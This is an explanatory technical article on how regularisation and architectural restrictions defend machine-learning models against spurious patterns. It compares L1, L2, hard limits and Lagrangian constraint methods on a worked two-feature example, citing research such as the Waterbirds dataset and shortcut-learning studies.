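# Regularisation and architectural restriction as defences against spurious learned patterns

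## Spurious patterns, gradient signals and the two kinds of defence

In machine learning, a spurious pattern is any regularity in the training data that the trained model should not rely on. Models learn such patterns because training favours whatever lowers the error on the training data, and a coincidence or a telltale image background can lower it as well as the features the model is meant to use. Engineers have two kinds of defence. Regularisation leaves the model able to use the pattern but penalises that use or makes it harder for training to reach. Architectural restriction makes the model unable to represent certain functions, for instance by withholding one of the inputs.

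### Training, hypothesis classes and overfitting

A supervised model is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. Each training example pairs an input with a label, the output the model should give. A loss function measures how far the model's outputs are from the labels; the mean squared error is a common choice. Gradient descent starts from some initial weights, often close to zero, and calculates for each weight how steeply the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats from the new weights. Each step replaces w with w − η∇L(w), where L is the loss, ∇L is the list of slopes (the gradient) and η is the step size.

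The hypothesis class of an architecture is the set of functions it can represent. A model of the form a + bx can represent only straight lines. A fifteenth-degree polynomial has sixteen weights and can pass exactly through any sixteen points with different x-values, even if the points are random. Most neural networks are similarly flexible. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), practitioners in image recognition and text classification typically choose among architectures that can all reach zero training error.

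A low training error is therefore weak evidence that a model is good. The generalisation error is the one that matters, and it is the error over the whole population from which the sample came. Engineers estimate it on examples kept out of training. A model that does well on its training examples and much worse on the held-out ones has overfitted.

Statisticians analyse overfitting through bias and variance. Suppose a laboratory drew a hundred training sets from one population and fitted the same kind of model to each. Bias is the distance between the average of the hundred predictions and the truth, and variance is the scatter of the predictions around their average. For squared error, the expected loss is the squared bias plus the variance plus noise that no model could remove. A straight line fitted to curved data has high bias but changes little from sample to sample, while an unpenalised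 fifteenth-degree polynomial fitted to twenty points has low bias but changes greatly. In the classical trade-off, a larger hypothesis class lowers bias and raises variance, so the error on new data first falls and then rises.

The bias-variance trade-off is less strict than older textbooks suggest. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls "trade-off" a misnomer because some models have both low bias and low variance. His example is a fifteenth-degree polynomial with a penalty that grows with the degree of each term. On three regression problems of differing complexity, it matched or beat both a quadratic and an unpenalised fifteenth-degree polynomial at every sample size. Large networks also show double descent, in which error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as the number of weights grows.

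### Chance patterns, shortcuts and corrupted patterns

The core feature of an input is the property that the correct answer depends on, such as the shape of a boat. A spurious feature correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it, such as the water around the boat. *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on text classifiers, defines an attribute a and a label y as spuriously correlated when P(y | a) differs from P(y), meaning that knowing the attribute changes the probability of the label. Core features also meet this condition, so someone who understands the task has to decide which of the qualifying attributes the model may use.

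A chance pattern exists only in the particular sample. If 50 patients each have 1,000 blood measurements unrelated to their illness, a typical measurement will still show a correlation with the illness of about 0.14 in size by chance. *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017) gives the exact distribution of such a correlation for independent Gaussian variables, which implies a median of about 0.46 for the largest of the 1,000. That median drops to 0.24 with 200 patients and 0.05 with 5,000. Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, simulated the same situation with 1,000 irrelevant variables and samples of 50, 100 and 200, and proved that in large samples the largest chance correlation shrinks as one over the square root of the sample size.

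Combinations of variables make the problem worse. In simulations with 60 observations of 6,400 independent variables, Fan, Han and Liu (2013) found in *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* that some combination of four irrelevant variables was practically indistinguishable from the target. A flexible model searches through such combinations automatically. Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026), in *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*, describe this as an implicit version of the look-elsewhere effect, a problem familiar to physicists in which a search in enough places turns up a striking fluctuation somewhere. The severity of the problem depends on the model's resolution, regularisation and architecture.

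A shortcut is a regularity that holds throughout the training distribution, however large the sample, but fails when conditions change. The standard example is recognising boats by the blue water around them. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) found that a classifier for the Pascal VOC image benchmark did this, relying mainly on water at the bottom of the picture. The same classifier recognised some horses by a copyright watermark, which appeared on about a fifth of the horse images and which nobody had noticed when the benchmark was set up. Such a model scores well on images that contain the shortcut but does badly on those that don't, such as a picture of a sailing boat on a trailer, an example given in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

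More data removes chance patterns but not shortcuts, because a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the correlation in the population. For an irrelevant blood measurement that correlation is zero, so the estimate shrinks towards zero. The correlation between boats and water is real, so another million photographs from the same source would only confirm it. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, observe that shortcuts have not disappeared as datasets have grown by orders of magnitude. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected 124 spurious correlations that mislead large vision-language models; in one, the model takes a person walking with ski poles to be skiing.

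Ordinary testing does not expose a shortcut either. In a toy experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left of the training images and moons in the other two corners. A small network learned the positions and accurately classified new images of the same kind, where a chance pattern would have failed. When the shapes appeared in other places, the network did no better than random guessing. The bias-variance analysis also fails to detect the shortcut, because it measures error on the population that supplied the training data, where the shortcut works.

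Wrong, biased or manipulated labels or examples produce a corrupted pattern. Wilson repeated a well-known experiment by altering a share of the labels in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model that is not a neural network, fitted every altered label, and its performance on new images worsened steadily as the share of altered labels grew. Extra data helps against random mistakes, which tend to cancel out, but not against consistent ones. If annotators label every husky as a wolf, a dataset with ten times as many huskies will have ten times as many wrong labels.

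The line between shortcuts and corrupted patterns is not always clear. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) point out in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* that, in crowdsourced data for judging whether one sentence contradicts another, words such as "never" and "nobody" are correlated with the label "contradiction". The pattern comes from how people produced the examples, but it would still hold however many sentences they wrote.

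### The gradient signal

A dataset usually contains more spurious correlations than a model ends up using, as *UNMASK* notes. Which ones it takes up depends in large part on their gradient signal: how fast the training loss falls as the model begins to use the pattern. For a linear model and squared loss the quantity has a simple form. Let the features xⱼ and the label y have mean zero, and let the loss be half the mean squared error:

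L(w) = ½ E[(Σ wⱼxⱼ − y)²]

The slope of the loss with respect to the weight wⱼ is −E[xⱼ(y − ŷ)], where ŷ is the model's current output. At the start all weights are zero, so ŷ is zero and the slope is −E[xⱼy], which is minus the covariance of the feature and the label. The gradient signal at the start of training is therefore that covariance, and it splits into three factors:

covariance = correlation × standard deviation of the feature × standard deviation of the label

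Later in training, the remaining error, y − ŷ, takes the place of the label. A feature loses its gradient signal once the model predicts the part of the label that correlates with it.

Neither a feature's correlation with the label nor its scale distinguishes core features from spurious ones. Experiments with neural networks confirm that both matter. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) varied how well a shortcut predicted the true label and found the shortcut more available to the model when the correlation was higher. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separated a feature's predictivity, how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, how easily a model can extract it. One way the study raised availability was to multiply a feature by a constant. When the less predictive feature was amplified enough, a network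 based its decisions on it. A large background in a photograph may have the same effect, since it fills many more pixels than the object in front of it.

### The running example

We can compare all the defences on one small problem. It has a core feature x and a spurious feature s, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The label equals x exactly. For example, x could be the shape of the object in the picture and s the blueness of the background. The model is linear, with output wₓx + wₛs. The loss is half the mean squared error over the whole population, so no pattern arises by chance and s is purely a shortcut. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, use the same two-feature structure to explain a dataset of coloured digits, where the digit is the core feature and the colour is the spurious one.

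The problem has two versions. In the equal-scale version, the starting gradients have magnitude 1 for x and 0.9 for s. In the large-scale version, s is multiplied by five. Its correlation with the label is still 0.9, but its standard deviation is now 5, so its starting gradient has magnitude 0.9 × 5 = 4.5.

| Version | Standard deviation of s | Starting gradient for x | Starting gradient for s | Weights (x, s) after full training, no defence |
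|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-scale | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | (1, 0) |
| Large-scale | 5 | 1 | 4.5 | (1, 0) |

A raw weight of 0.2 on the enlarged feature moves the output as far as a weight of 1 on the original. To keep the two versions comparable, the example gives all weights per standard deviation of the feature, so a weight of 1 on s means that the output rises by 1 when s rises by one standard deviation. The gradients in the table are with respect to the raw weights, because training adjusts those.

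Full training without a defence ends at (1, 0) in both versions. With weights per standard deviation, the loss is

L = ½[(wₓ − 1)² + 1.8(wₓ − 1)wₛ + wₛ²]

and this is zero only at wₓ = 1 and wₛ = 0. The feature s is a tempting substitute all the same. A model that used s alone, with weight 0.9, would cut the loss from 0.5 to 0.095. What gives it away is the part of s that x does not account for, which has variance 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 and adds error to any model that puts weight on s. Had the correlation been exactly 1, every pair of weights with sum 1 would fit perfectly, and the data could not settle the matter.

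The result also holds on average when labels are noisy. Bombari and Mondelli proved that linear regression without a penalty, given enough examples for a unique solution, has zero expected reliance on the spurious feature. Any weight on s in a solution to the running example therefore comes from the defence. Real networks are more prone to this reliance even before a defence is applied. Hermann and colleagues found that linear models were relatively unbiased, but a single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to bias a model towards the more available feature.

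### Measuring reliance and worst-group accuracy

Reliance is the amount by which a model's output changes when only the spurious feature changes. In the running example, it is the weight on s. For richer inputs, researchers have to separate the spurious feature from the core one before they can measure reliance. Bombari and Mondelli keep the spurious part of an input, say the blue background of a boat picture, and replace the core part with an unrelated one, say a truck. They measure the covariance between the model's output and the original label, "boat". This covariance is zero if the output doesn't depend on the background, and in the running example it equals 0.9 times the weight on s.

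When the core feature does not predict the label perfectly, the best possible classifier may also use the spurious feature, so zero reliance on it is not always the right target. Hermann and colleagues therefore compute how much the statistically optimal classifier relies on the spurious feature in the same data, and subtract that from the trained model's reliance to measure only the excess.

Worst-group accuracy measures the damage done by spurious patterns. The tester divides the examples into groups, one for each combination of label and spurious feature, and reports the accuracy in the group where the model does worst. Sagawa and colleagues built a dataset for this purpose, Waterbirds, by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images, or 1.2 per cent, show waterbirds on land, so a model could get all of them wrong and lose only about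 one percentage point of average accuracy. Their standard network scored 97.3 per cent on average and 60.0 per cent in its worst group.

The measure requires someone to know the spurious feature beforehand so that they can define the groups. A low score also does not identify its cause. The standard network classified even the rare training images perfectly but failed on new ones of the same kind, so overfitting to a handful of examples contributed to the result along with the shortcut.

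### The two families of defence

Regularisation changes the training process or the loss. An L2 penalty adds a term to the loss proportional to the sum of the squared weights. An L1 penalty uses the absolute values of the weights instead, which tends to set many of them to exactly zero. Dropout switches off a random selection of neurons for each batch of training examples, so that no neuron can depend on any particular other neuron. Early stopping ends training before the loss reaches its minimum, usually when the error on held-out data stops improving. Researchers have also designed penalties to keep one strong feature from blocking the learning of the others.

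Usage of the word "regularisation" varies. In *Regularisation in neural networks*, a survey with tests on ten datasets, Opperman, Bosman and Malan (2026) count architectural choices as regularisation and treat dropout as one such choice. In their tests, the benefit of each technique depended on the dataset, and in many cases regularisation made performance worse.

Architectural restriction acts before learning begins. In the terms of *A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks* (2022), it narrows the set of prediction rules from which learning then chooses. The bluntest restriction removes the spurious feature from the inputs. A concept bottleneck forces all information through a short list of human-named properties, such as wing colour or beak shape. Weight sharing applies the same weights at every position in an image; Geirhos and colleagues remark that a convolutional network,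 which shares weights in this way, could not have taken the positional shortcut with the stars and moons. Symmetry constraints keep the output fixed when the input undergoes a given change, such as a rotation. Monotonicity constraints allow the output to move in only one direction as a chosen input rises.

A restriction works only if the excluded information can't reach the model another way. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that identified the hospital each X-ray came from, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its prediction. Deleting the hospital's name from the records would not have removed the token from the image. A leak is a route like this one, through which excluded information still reaches the output.

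## How a penalty differs from a hard limit

A penalty and a hard limit can lead to the same model on one dataset, but they respond differently when the gradient signal of a pattern grows. To see why, suppose a model has a single weight w and its loss is −gw, where g > 0. Gradient descent then pushes w upwards with constant strength g.

### One weight under a constant gradient

An L2 penalty adds ½λw² to the loss, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The slope of this term is λw, so the pull toward zero grows with the weight. The weight settles where this pull balances g, the opposing gradient from the rest of the loss, at w = g/λ. A gradient ten times as large therefore produces a weight ten times as large.

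An L1 penalty of λ|w| has slope λ for every positive w, however small. Here g is the rate at which raising w from zero lowers the loss, before the penalty is added. If g is at most λ, the penalty rises at least as fast as the loss falls, so w stays at zero. If g exceeds λ and stays constant as w rises, w grows without end. Real losses flatten out as the model's error shrinks, which stops the growth at some point. For example, if the loss is half the mean squared error and the feature has variance 1, the loss falls at a rate of g − w at weight w, so the weight settles at g − λ.

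A hard limit of 1 on the size of w lets the weight rise to 1 and no further, and the gradient affects only how soon it gets there. An architecture without w behaves as if the weight were always zero. The table gives the final weight under the constant gradient, with λ = 1 for both penalties.

| Defence | g = 0.5 | g = 5 | g = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 penalty | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| L1 penalty | 0 | grows without end | grows without end |
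| Hard limit of 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Architecture without w | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A penalty can be stricter than the limit. At g = 0.5, the limit allows a weight of 1, while the L2 penalty holds the weight at 0.5 and the L1 penalty holds it at zero. Penalties work well against weak gradient signals, such as those from chance correlations in a large sample, but only the limit or removing the weight entirely keeps w small when the signal is strong.

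The choice of optimiser can turn a penalty into a limit. Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, divides each gradient by a running estimate of its recent size, so a constant gradient produces steps of the same length whether it is 0.5 or 50. AdamW, a version commonly used to train language models, also shrinks each weight directly by a small fraction at every step. In the one-weight example, each step adds η to the weight and removes ηλw, so w settles at 1/λ for any positive g. Xie and Li (2024) proved more generally, in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, that if AdamW converges, it ends at a point that meets the standard optimality conditions for minimising the loss with every weight between −1/λ and 1/λ. Their proof assumes that every step uses the whole dataset, whereas engineers train large models on random batches.

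### Equivalence under convexity

The same comparison applies to models with many weights. Let L(w) be the loss and R(w) the quantity we want to control, such as the sum of the squared weights. The penalised problem is to minimise L(w) + λR(w). The constrained problem is to minimise L(w) among the models with R(w) ≤ ε, where ε is the limit.

Every solution of the penalised problem also solves some constrained problem, as *Biomedical Image Reconstruction* (2019) states in a theorem. If the penalised solution has R(w) = ε, it has the lowest loss of any model with R no greater than ε, because a model with a lower loss within that limit would also have a lower penalised total.

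The reverse holds if L and R are convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on the graph never passes below the graph. *Non-Sparse Regularization for Multiple Kernel Learning* (2010) proves that in this case each positive λ has a matching ε and vice versa. The limit must exclude the models that would be best without it, and a technical condition must hold, for which it is enough that some model lies strictly within the limit. The matching λ is the Lagrange multiplier of the constraint, the rate at which loosening the limit slightly would reduce the lowest achievable loss. For linear regression with a limit on the sum of the absolute weights, *On the performance of algorithms for the minimization of ℓ₁-penalized functionals* (2007) shows that this λ is, up to a constant factor, the largest gradient that remains at the constrained solution.

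The equivalence is consistent with the table because the matching coefficient depends on the gradient. At g = 5, an L2 penalty with λ = 5 gives the same weight as a limit of 1. If the gradient rises to 50, the same penalty gives a weight of 10, and matching the limit requires λ = 50. An engineer who does not know how strong a spurious pattern is cannot, therefore, work out in advance which penalty matches the limit they want.

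### Failure without convexity

The losses of neural networks are not convex, so there may be no penalty coefficient that gives the same solution as a given limit. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) demonstrate this with a one-variable example in *Position*, their paper arguing for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning. The problem is to minimise cos(x) for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin(x) ≤ ε. Over this range cos(x) falls and sin(x) rises, so the solution is the largest x that the limit allows, arcsin(ε). With ε = 0.5, the solution is x ≈ 0.524, where cos(x) ≈ 0.866.

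The penalised version minimises cos(x) + λ sin(x). For every λ ≥ 0, this sum is concave over the interval, so its minimum lies at an endpoint. The sum is 1 at x = 0 and λ at x = π/2. If λ is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin(x) = 1 violates the limit. If λ is above 1, the minimum is at 0, where sin(x) = 0 is far inside the limit and cos(x) is as large as it can be. If λ = 1, both endpoints are minima. No value of λ gives the solution to the constrained problem, x ≈ 0.524. Even the correct Lagrange multiplier, about 0.577 for this limit, fails because it makes the sum largest at that solution.

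The best achievable trade-offs between the loss and the controlled quantity form a curve. A fixed penalty can reach a point on this curve only where the curve coincides with its convex envelope, roughly the shape of a string pulled tight beneath it. Checking this beforehand requires solving the constrained problem near the limit. Penalties can also fail to reach some trade-offs outside neural networks. *Regularization of ill-posed problems with non-negative solutions* (2018) points to a counterexample in inverse problems, where the task is to reconstruct a cause from indirect measurements.

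The argument applies to penalties on the quantity itself. A classical penalty method instead penalises only the violation, for example using the square of the amount by which sin(x) exceeds ε. Ramirez and colleagues consider such methods legitimate ways to solve the constrained problem.

### The cost of finding a coefficient

Even where a suitable coefficient exists, finding it can take many training runs. Ramirez and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and required at most half of its connections to remain active. The penalty was λ times the share of active connections. They began with λ = 0.001, which left 84.5 per cent of the connections active, and λ = 1, which left 25.3 per cent. They searched between these values, halving the interval on a logarithmic scale each time. The next five runs gave 68.1, 54.2, 39.0, 46.9 and 50.5 per cent. They accepted the last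 because it was within one percentage point of the target. The search took seven full training runs and still ended slightly above the limit.

This experiment shows that tuning takes effort, but it does not show any loss of accuracy. Ramirez and colleagues say that removing too many connections can hurt performance, yet training accuracy was at least 99.96 per cent in all seven runs.

The search repeats one that Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues (2022) reported in *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization*. They also tested a larger image classifier, where changing the penalty's strength over several orders of magnitude had little effect. More than 80 per cent of the classifier's switchable units stayed active, and then the share dropped abruptly below 40 per cent. When they imposed the desired share as a constraint instead, training reached it consistently over a wide range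 of targets.

In a second task, Ramirez and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to 400 points in the plane, half of them in each class. They required the average predicted probability of class 0 to be at least 70 per cent. Without the requirement, the average was 50 per cent and the classifier was 99.75 per cent accurate, so the requirement conflicted with the data. They tried twenty penalty coefficients between 0 and 100. The fourteen smallest left the average at 54 per cent or less, and the six largest pushed it to about 75 per cent or more. Of the results that met the requirement, the closest to 70 per cent came from a coefficient of 2.15 and had an accuracy of 74 per cent. The Lagrangian method, which adjusts the coefficient during training, reached 70 per cent with an accuracy of 84 per cent for fifteen of twenty step sizes drawn from the same list of values.

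The comparison is about ease of tuning and does not prove that a penalty could never work here. The multiplier ended at 1.83, which was not among the penalty coefficients tried. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search between 1 and 2.15 might well find a coefficient that meets the target.

Another objection to penalties is that they weaken accountability. Someone who loosens a hard limit openly changes the requirement, but lowering a penalty coefficient has the same effect and can pass for routine tuning.

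### The Lagrangian method

The Lagrangian method replaces the fixed coefficient with a multiplier that usually starts at zero and changes during training. Each round makes two updates:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(R(w) − ε))

w ← w − η∇[L(w) + λR(w)]

When the model violates the limit, the first update raises λ by an amount proportional to the violation. When the model is inside the limit, the update lowers λ, but never below zero. The second update is an ordinary gradient step on the penalised loss with the current λ. If the step size α is zero, the method reduces to a fixed penalty. If α is positive, λ keeps rising as long as a strong pattern keeps the model over the limit, so nobody needs to know the pattern's strength beforehand.

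The extra computation is small. In timing tests by Ramirez and colleagues, a constrained run took 1.6 per cent longer than a penalised one on a sparsity task and 5.2 per cent longer on the probability task.

The same idea works for ordinary weight decay. *Improving Deep Learning Optimization through Constrained Parameter Regularization* (2023) sets an upper limit on the size of each weight matrix and gives each matrix its own multiplier, instead of the standard single coefficient for all of them.

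The simple updates do not always settle. In the one-weight example with g = 5 and the limit w ≤ 1, the multiplier λ stops changing only when w = 1, and the weight only when λ = 5. When w first reaches 1, λ is still zero, so the weight overshoots. By the time λ has brought w back to 1, λ is above 5, so w falls below 1. With small steps, the weight keeps swinging around the limit. Ramirez and colleagues report similar behaviour on the cosine problem, where the simple updates either oscillated or stopped at an end of the interval.

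Damping can stop the oscillation. One approach calculates the multiplier from both the current violation and the accumulated total, so the multiplier reacts sooner. An equivalent approach, the augmented Lagrangian, adds a penalty on the squared violation. In the cosine problem, this penalty can turn the top of the hump into a local minimum. With damped updates, Ramirez and colleagues found the correct solution to that problem at every limit they tried, from 0.1 to 0.8. *AL-CoLe* (2025) proves that the augmented Lagrangian can restore the equivalence between a constrained learning problem and its multiplier form without convexity, under several assumptions about the model and the constraints.

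Accumulated violations can also cause too much regularisation, because the multiplier stays high for a while after the model meets the limit and keeps pushing the model further inside it. Gallego-Posada and colleagues therefore reset the multiplier to zero as soon as the model satisfies the constraint.

### Arguments against constraints

A penalty sometimes describes what an engineer wants better than a hard limit does. Ramirez and colleagues argue for hard limits only where a requirement is non-negotiable, and accept penalties for preferences and for ordinary regularisers with no natural threshold. A general wish for smaller weights is a preference, as is the usual wish to keep a fine-tuned language model close to the original. A rule that a medical model must not use the hospital's identity is a requirement.

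Constrained problems are also harder to optimise. Random batches give noisy estimates of the violation, and damping adds settings to tune. In *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018) describe the Lagrangian method as a game in which one player chooses the weights to lower the Lagrangian and the other chooses the multipliers to raise it. Without convexity, the game may have no stable pair of choices. Under general conditions, it has a stable pair of random strategies, and they prove that with m constraints such a pair needs at most m + 1 models.

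Such a mixture may not be acceptable in practice. In the cosine problem with ε = 0.5, a fair coin toss between x = 0 and x = π/2 gives an average sine of 0.5, so it satisfies the limit on average but violates it half the time.

Hard constraints have had mixed results in practice. Márquez-Neila, Salzmann and Fua (2017), in *Imposing Hard Constraints on Deep Networks*, trained a network to estimate the three-dimensional positions of 17 body joints from a photograph, with constraints on the joints' relative positions. They expected hard constraints to beat penalties, but penalties gave better results and required far less computation. They attributed this to the method's linear approximations of the constraints at each step, which often duplicate or contradict one another. Their method solved a large system of equations at each step, so the result is weaker evidence against multiplier updates,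 which need less computation. Still, the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* also describes penalties as much more robust in practice than satisfying constraints exactly.

Another objection is that if training enforces a constraint by measuring it on the training examples, the model may satisfy it there and violate it on new data. Cotter and colleagues call this problem vital but leave it outside the scope of their work. Ramirez and colleagues reply that a penalty measured on the same examples generalises no better. That is a fair answer to advocates of penalties, but it doesn't help someone who needs a guarantee. A limit on how much a model relies on the background has this weakness if engineers measure reliance only on training images, because the model may respond differently to new backgrounds.

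Building the limit into the architecture avoids the problem for some kinds of constraint. *HardNet* (2024) is a framework for constructing networks whose outputs satisfy given constraints by design, regardless of the training sample. Similarly, a model that never receives s, directly or through a leak, does not rely on it for any input.

### A limit on the wrong quantity

An engineer can limit or remove the weight on a spurious feature only after identifying the feature. Otherwise, a common choice is to control something more general, such as the total size of the weights, which may not restrict the functions the model can represent at all. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) keep the size of each weight matrix in a language model exactly constant to speed up training. They show that this need not remove any function from the hypothesis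 class. Many such networks have a separate trainable scaling factor that can restore whatever scale the fixed matrix lacks.

A limit that does restrict the model may still favour the spurious pattern. Take the large-scale version of the running example, in which s has a standard deviation of 5, and suppose that the absolute values of the two raw weights may add up to at most 0.1. The best model within this limit puts the whole 0.1 on s and nothing on x. Its reliance on s is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, and its loss is 0.175, compared with a loss of 0.5 for a model with zero weights. Putting the whole 0.1 on x instead would lower the loss only to 0.405. The best model gives no weight to x, the core feature, until the limit rises above about 0.17.

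This happens because the loss initially falls 4.5 times as fast per unit of raw weight on s as on x, and s still has the larger gradient when the allowance runs out. In the equal-scale version, x has the slightly larger gradient, so the same limit gives x the whole allowance. Separate limits of 0.1 on each raw weight do not solve the problem in the large-scale version, because both weights rise to 0.1 and a change of one standard deviation in s then moves the output five times as far as the same change in x.

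## L2 penalties and weight decay

An L2 penalty removes most of a model's weight along directions in which the data vary little, but almost none along those in which they vary a lot. Many of the patterns a model learns by chance lie in low-variance directions, while many shortcuts, such as a blue background, lie in high-variance ones. The penalty is therefore a better defence against chance patterns than against shortcuts, and it can make a model rely on a shortcut it would not have used without the penalty.

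### Ridge shrinkage

Statisticians call linear regression with an L2 penalty ridge regression. It minimises half the mean squared error plus ½λ times the sum of the squared weights. Take a single feature with mean zero and variance v, and let w* be the best weight without a penalty. Moving the weight from w* to w raises the error term by ½v(w − w*)², so ridge regression minimises

½v(w − w*)² + ½λw²

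The slope of this expression is v(w − w*) + λw, which is zero at

w = w* × v/(v + λ)

The penalty shrinks the weight on a feature with variance v to a fraction v/(v + λ) of its unpenalised value. With λ = 0.1, this fraction is 99 per cent for a feature with variance 10, half for one with variance 0.1, and 1 per cent for one with variance 0.001.

The formula also works for correlated features after a change of axes. Any set of features has principal directions, which are uncorrelated combinations of the features. Rotating the axes to these directions leaves the sum of the squared weights unchanged, so the problem splits into separate one-feature problems. The weight along each direction keeps its own fraction v/(v + λ).

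Regularisation also has a Bayesian interpretation, which Ting (2026) develops for linear regression in *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy*. An L2 penalty corresponds to a prior belief that each weight comes from a normal distribution centred on zero. A larger λ means a narrower distribution. The width is the same for every raw weight, whatever the feature's units, so a feature's scale affects how much the penalty shrinks its weight.

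### Chance patterns and high-variance shortcuts

Suppose 100 training labels contain random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The noise will correlate slightly with every direction in the data, and unpenalised regression will fit these chance correlations. Along a direction with variance v, the resulting error in the weight is typically about 1/√(100v), which is 0.1 for a variance of 1 and 1 for a variance of 0.01. The error is larger in the second case because the inputs vary so little that the model needs a large weight to fit anything. An L2 penalty with λ = 0.1 reduces both errors to about 0.09, cutting the first by one-eleventh and the second by ten-elevenths. High-dimensional data often have a few directions with high variance and many with low variance, so the penalty can remove much of the chance fitting with little harm.

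A shortcut such as a blue background changes many pixels together and so produces a direction with high variance. If that variance is 25, the direction keeps 99.6 per cent of its weight at λ = 0.1 and 96 per cent at λ = 1.

The penalty responds only to variance, so it also suppresses some useful features. A hairline fracture that alters a few pixels of an X-ray is a core feature with low variance, and the penalty suppresses it. In the earlier example of 1,000 blood measurements, all on the same scale, the penalty would shrink the weight on a useful measurement about as much as the weights on the useless ones.

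An L2 penalty does not reliably improve performance even on ordinary test data. Opperman and colleagues tested an L2 term on ten datasets of numerical records rather than images, and it significantly improved the score on only one.

### The running example with an L2 penalty

In the equal-scale version of the running example, x and s both have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. One principal direction gives them equal weights, (1, 1), and has variance 1.9. The other gives them opposite weights, (1, −1), and has variance 0.1. The unpenalised solution, (1, 0), is half of (1, 1) plus half of (1, −1). At λ = 0.1, the penalty keeps 1.9/2.0 = 95 per cent of the first half and 0.1/0.2 = 50 per cent of the second:

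0.475 × (1, 1) + 0.25 × (1, −1) = (0.725, 0.225)

Without the penalty, the two halves cancelled exactly on s. The penalty shrinks them unequally, so they no longer cancel and the model relies on s. The table shows the solutions for both versions, again with weights per standard deviation.

| λ | Equal-scale weights (x, s) | Large-scale weights (x, s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 0.1 | (0.725, 0.225) | (0.659, 0.306) |
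| 1 | (0.373, 0.282) | (0.181, 0.709) |
| 10 | (0.085, 0.075) | (0.040, 0.617) |

In the equal-scale version, splitting weight between x and s lowers the penalty because the penalty is on squared weights. Two weights of 0.5 incur half the penalty of a single weight of 1, and the split loses little accuracy because x and s usually agree. Reliance on s peaks at 0.31, when λ is about 0.44, and then falls because the penalty shrinks all the weights. The weight on s never exceeds the weight on x.

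In the large-scale version, s also needs only a fifth of the raw weight that x needs to move the output by the same amount, so it incurs a twenty-fifth of the penalty. The model relies more on s than on x once λ exceeds about 0.22, and its reliance on s reaches a maximum of 0.74. At λ = 1, the mean squared error is only 0.13 in the training population. If s loses its connection with x, the error rises to 1.17, higher than the error of 1 for a model that always outputs zero.

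Engineers often rescale every input to variance 1 before applying an L2 penalty, which would turn the large-scale version into the equal-scale one. This works only if the spurious feature occupies a single input. Suppose 25 pixels all carry the same value of s, even after rescaling to variance 1. The model can give each pixel a twenty-fifth of the total weight, and the penalty is then the same as for one input with a standard deviation of 5.

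### The trade-off between test loss and reliance

Bombari and Mondelli analysed the same effect for high-dimensional inputs. In their model, each input has a core part and a spurious part, each made up of d Gaussian numbers, and the label is a weighted sum of the core numbers plus noise. Their measure of reliance from the first section, C, is the covariance between the original label and the output after a swap of the core part. For the equal-scale solutions, C rises from 0.9 × 0.225 = 0.20 at λ = 0.1 to 0.9 × 0.282 = 0.25 at λ = 1.

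A high C implies errors when conditions change. If the outputs and the correct answers both have mean 0 and variance 1, the mean squared error on inputs with independent core and spurious parts is at least 2 − 2√(1 − C²), which is about 0.27 for C = 0.5.

Without a penalty, the expected value of C is zero, given enough examples. The learned weights then equal the true weights, which are zero on the spurious part, plus a label-noise term that averages to zero. In any one training run C will differ somewhat from zero, but Bombari and Mondelli showed that this difference approaches zero as d grows, provided the number of examples n grows faster than d.

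With a penalty, when n and d are both large, C is close to

θ*ᵀ Σ(Σ + τI)⁻¹ P Σθ*

Here θ* is the list of true weights, Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, I is the identity matrix, and P keeps the spurious part of a vector and sets the rest to zero. The effective penalty τ is larger than λ because the sample is finite. With 800 input numbers and 2,000 examples, τ is at most 1.67 times λ. As the sample grows relative to the number of inputs, τ approaches λ. In that limit, the formula gives exactly 0.9 times the weight on s for the running example.

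The formula implies several upper bounds on C. C cannot exceed the strength of the correlation between the core and spurious parts, and it tends to zero for very large λ because the model's whole output does. When λ is small, the bound grows in proportion to τ. It also grows with the largest variance in the spurious part and with how closely the core part determines the spurious part. Both of these factors are present in the running example, where s has a fivefold scale and x leaves a variance of only 0.19 unexplained.

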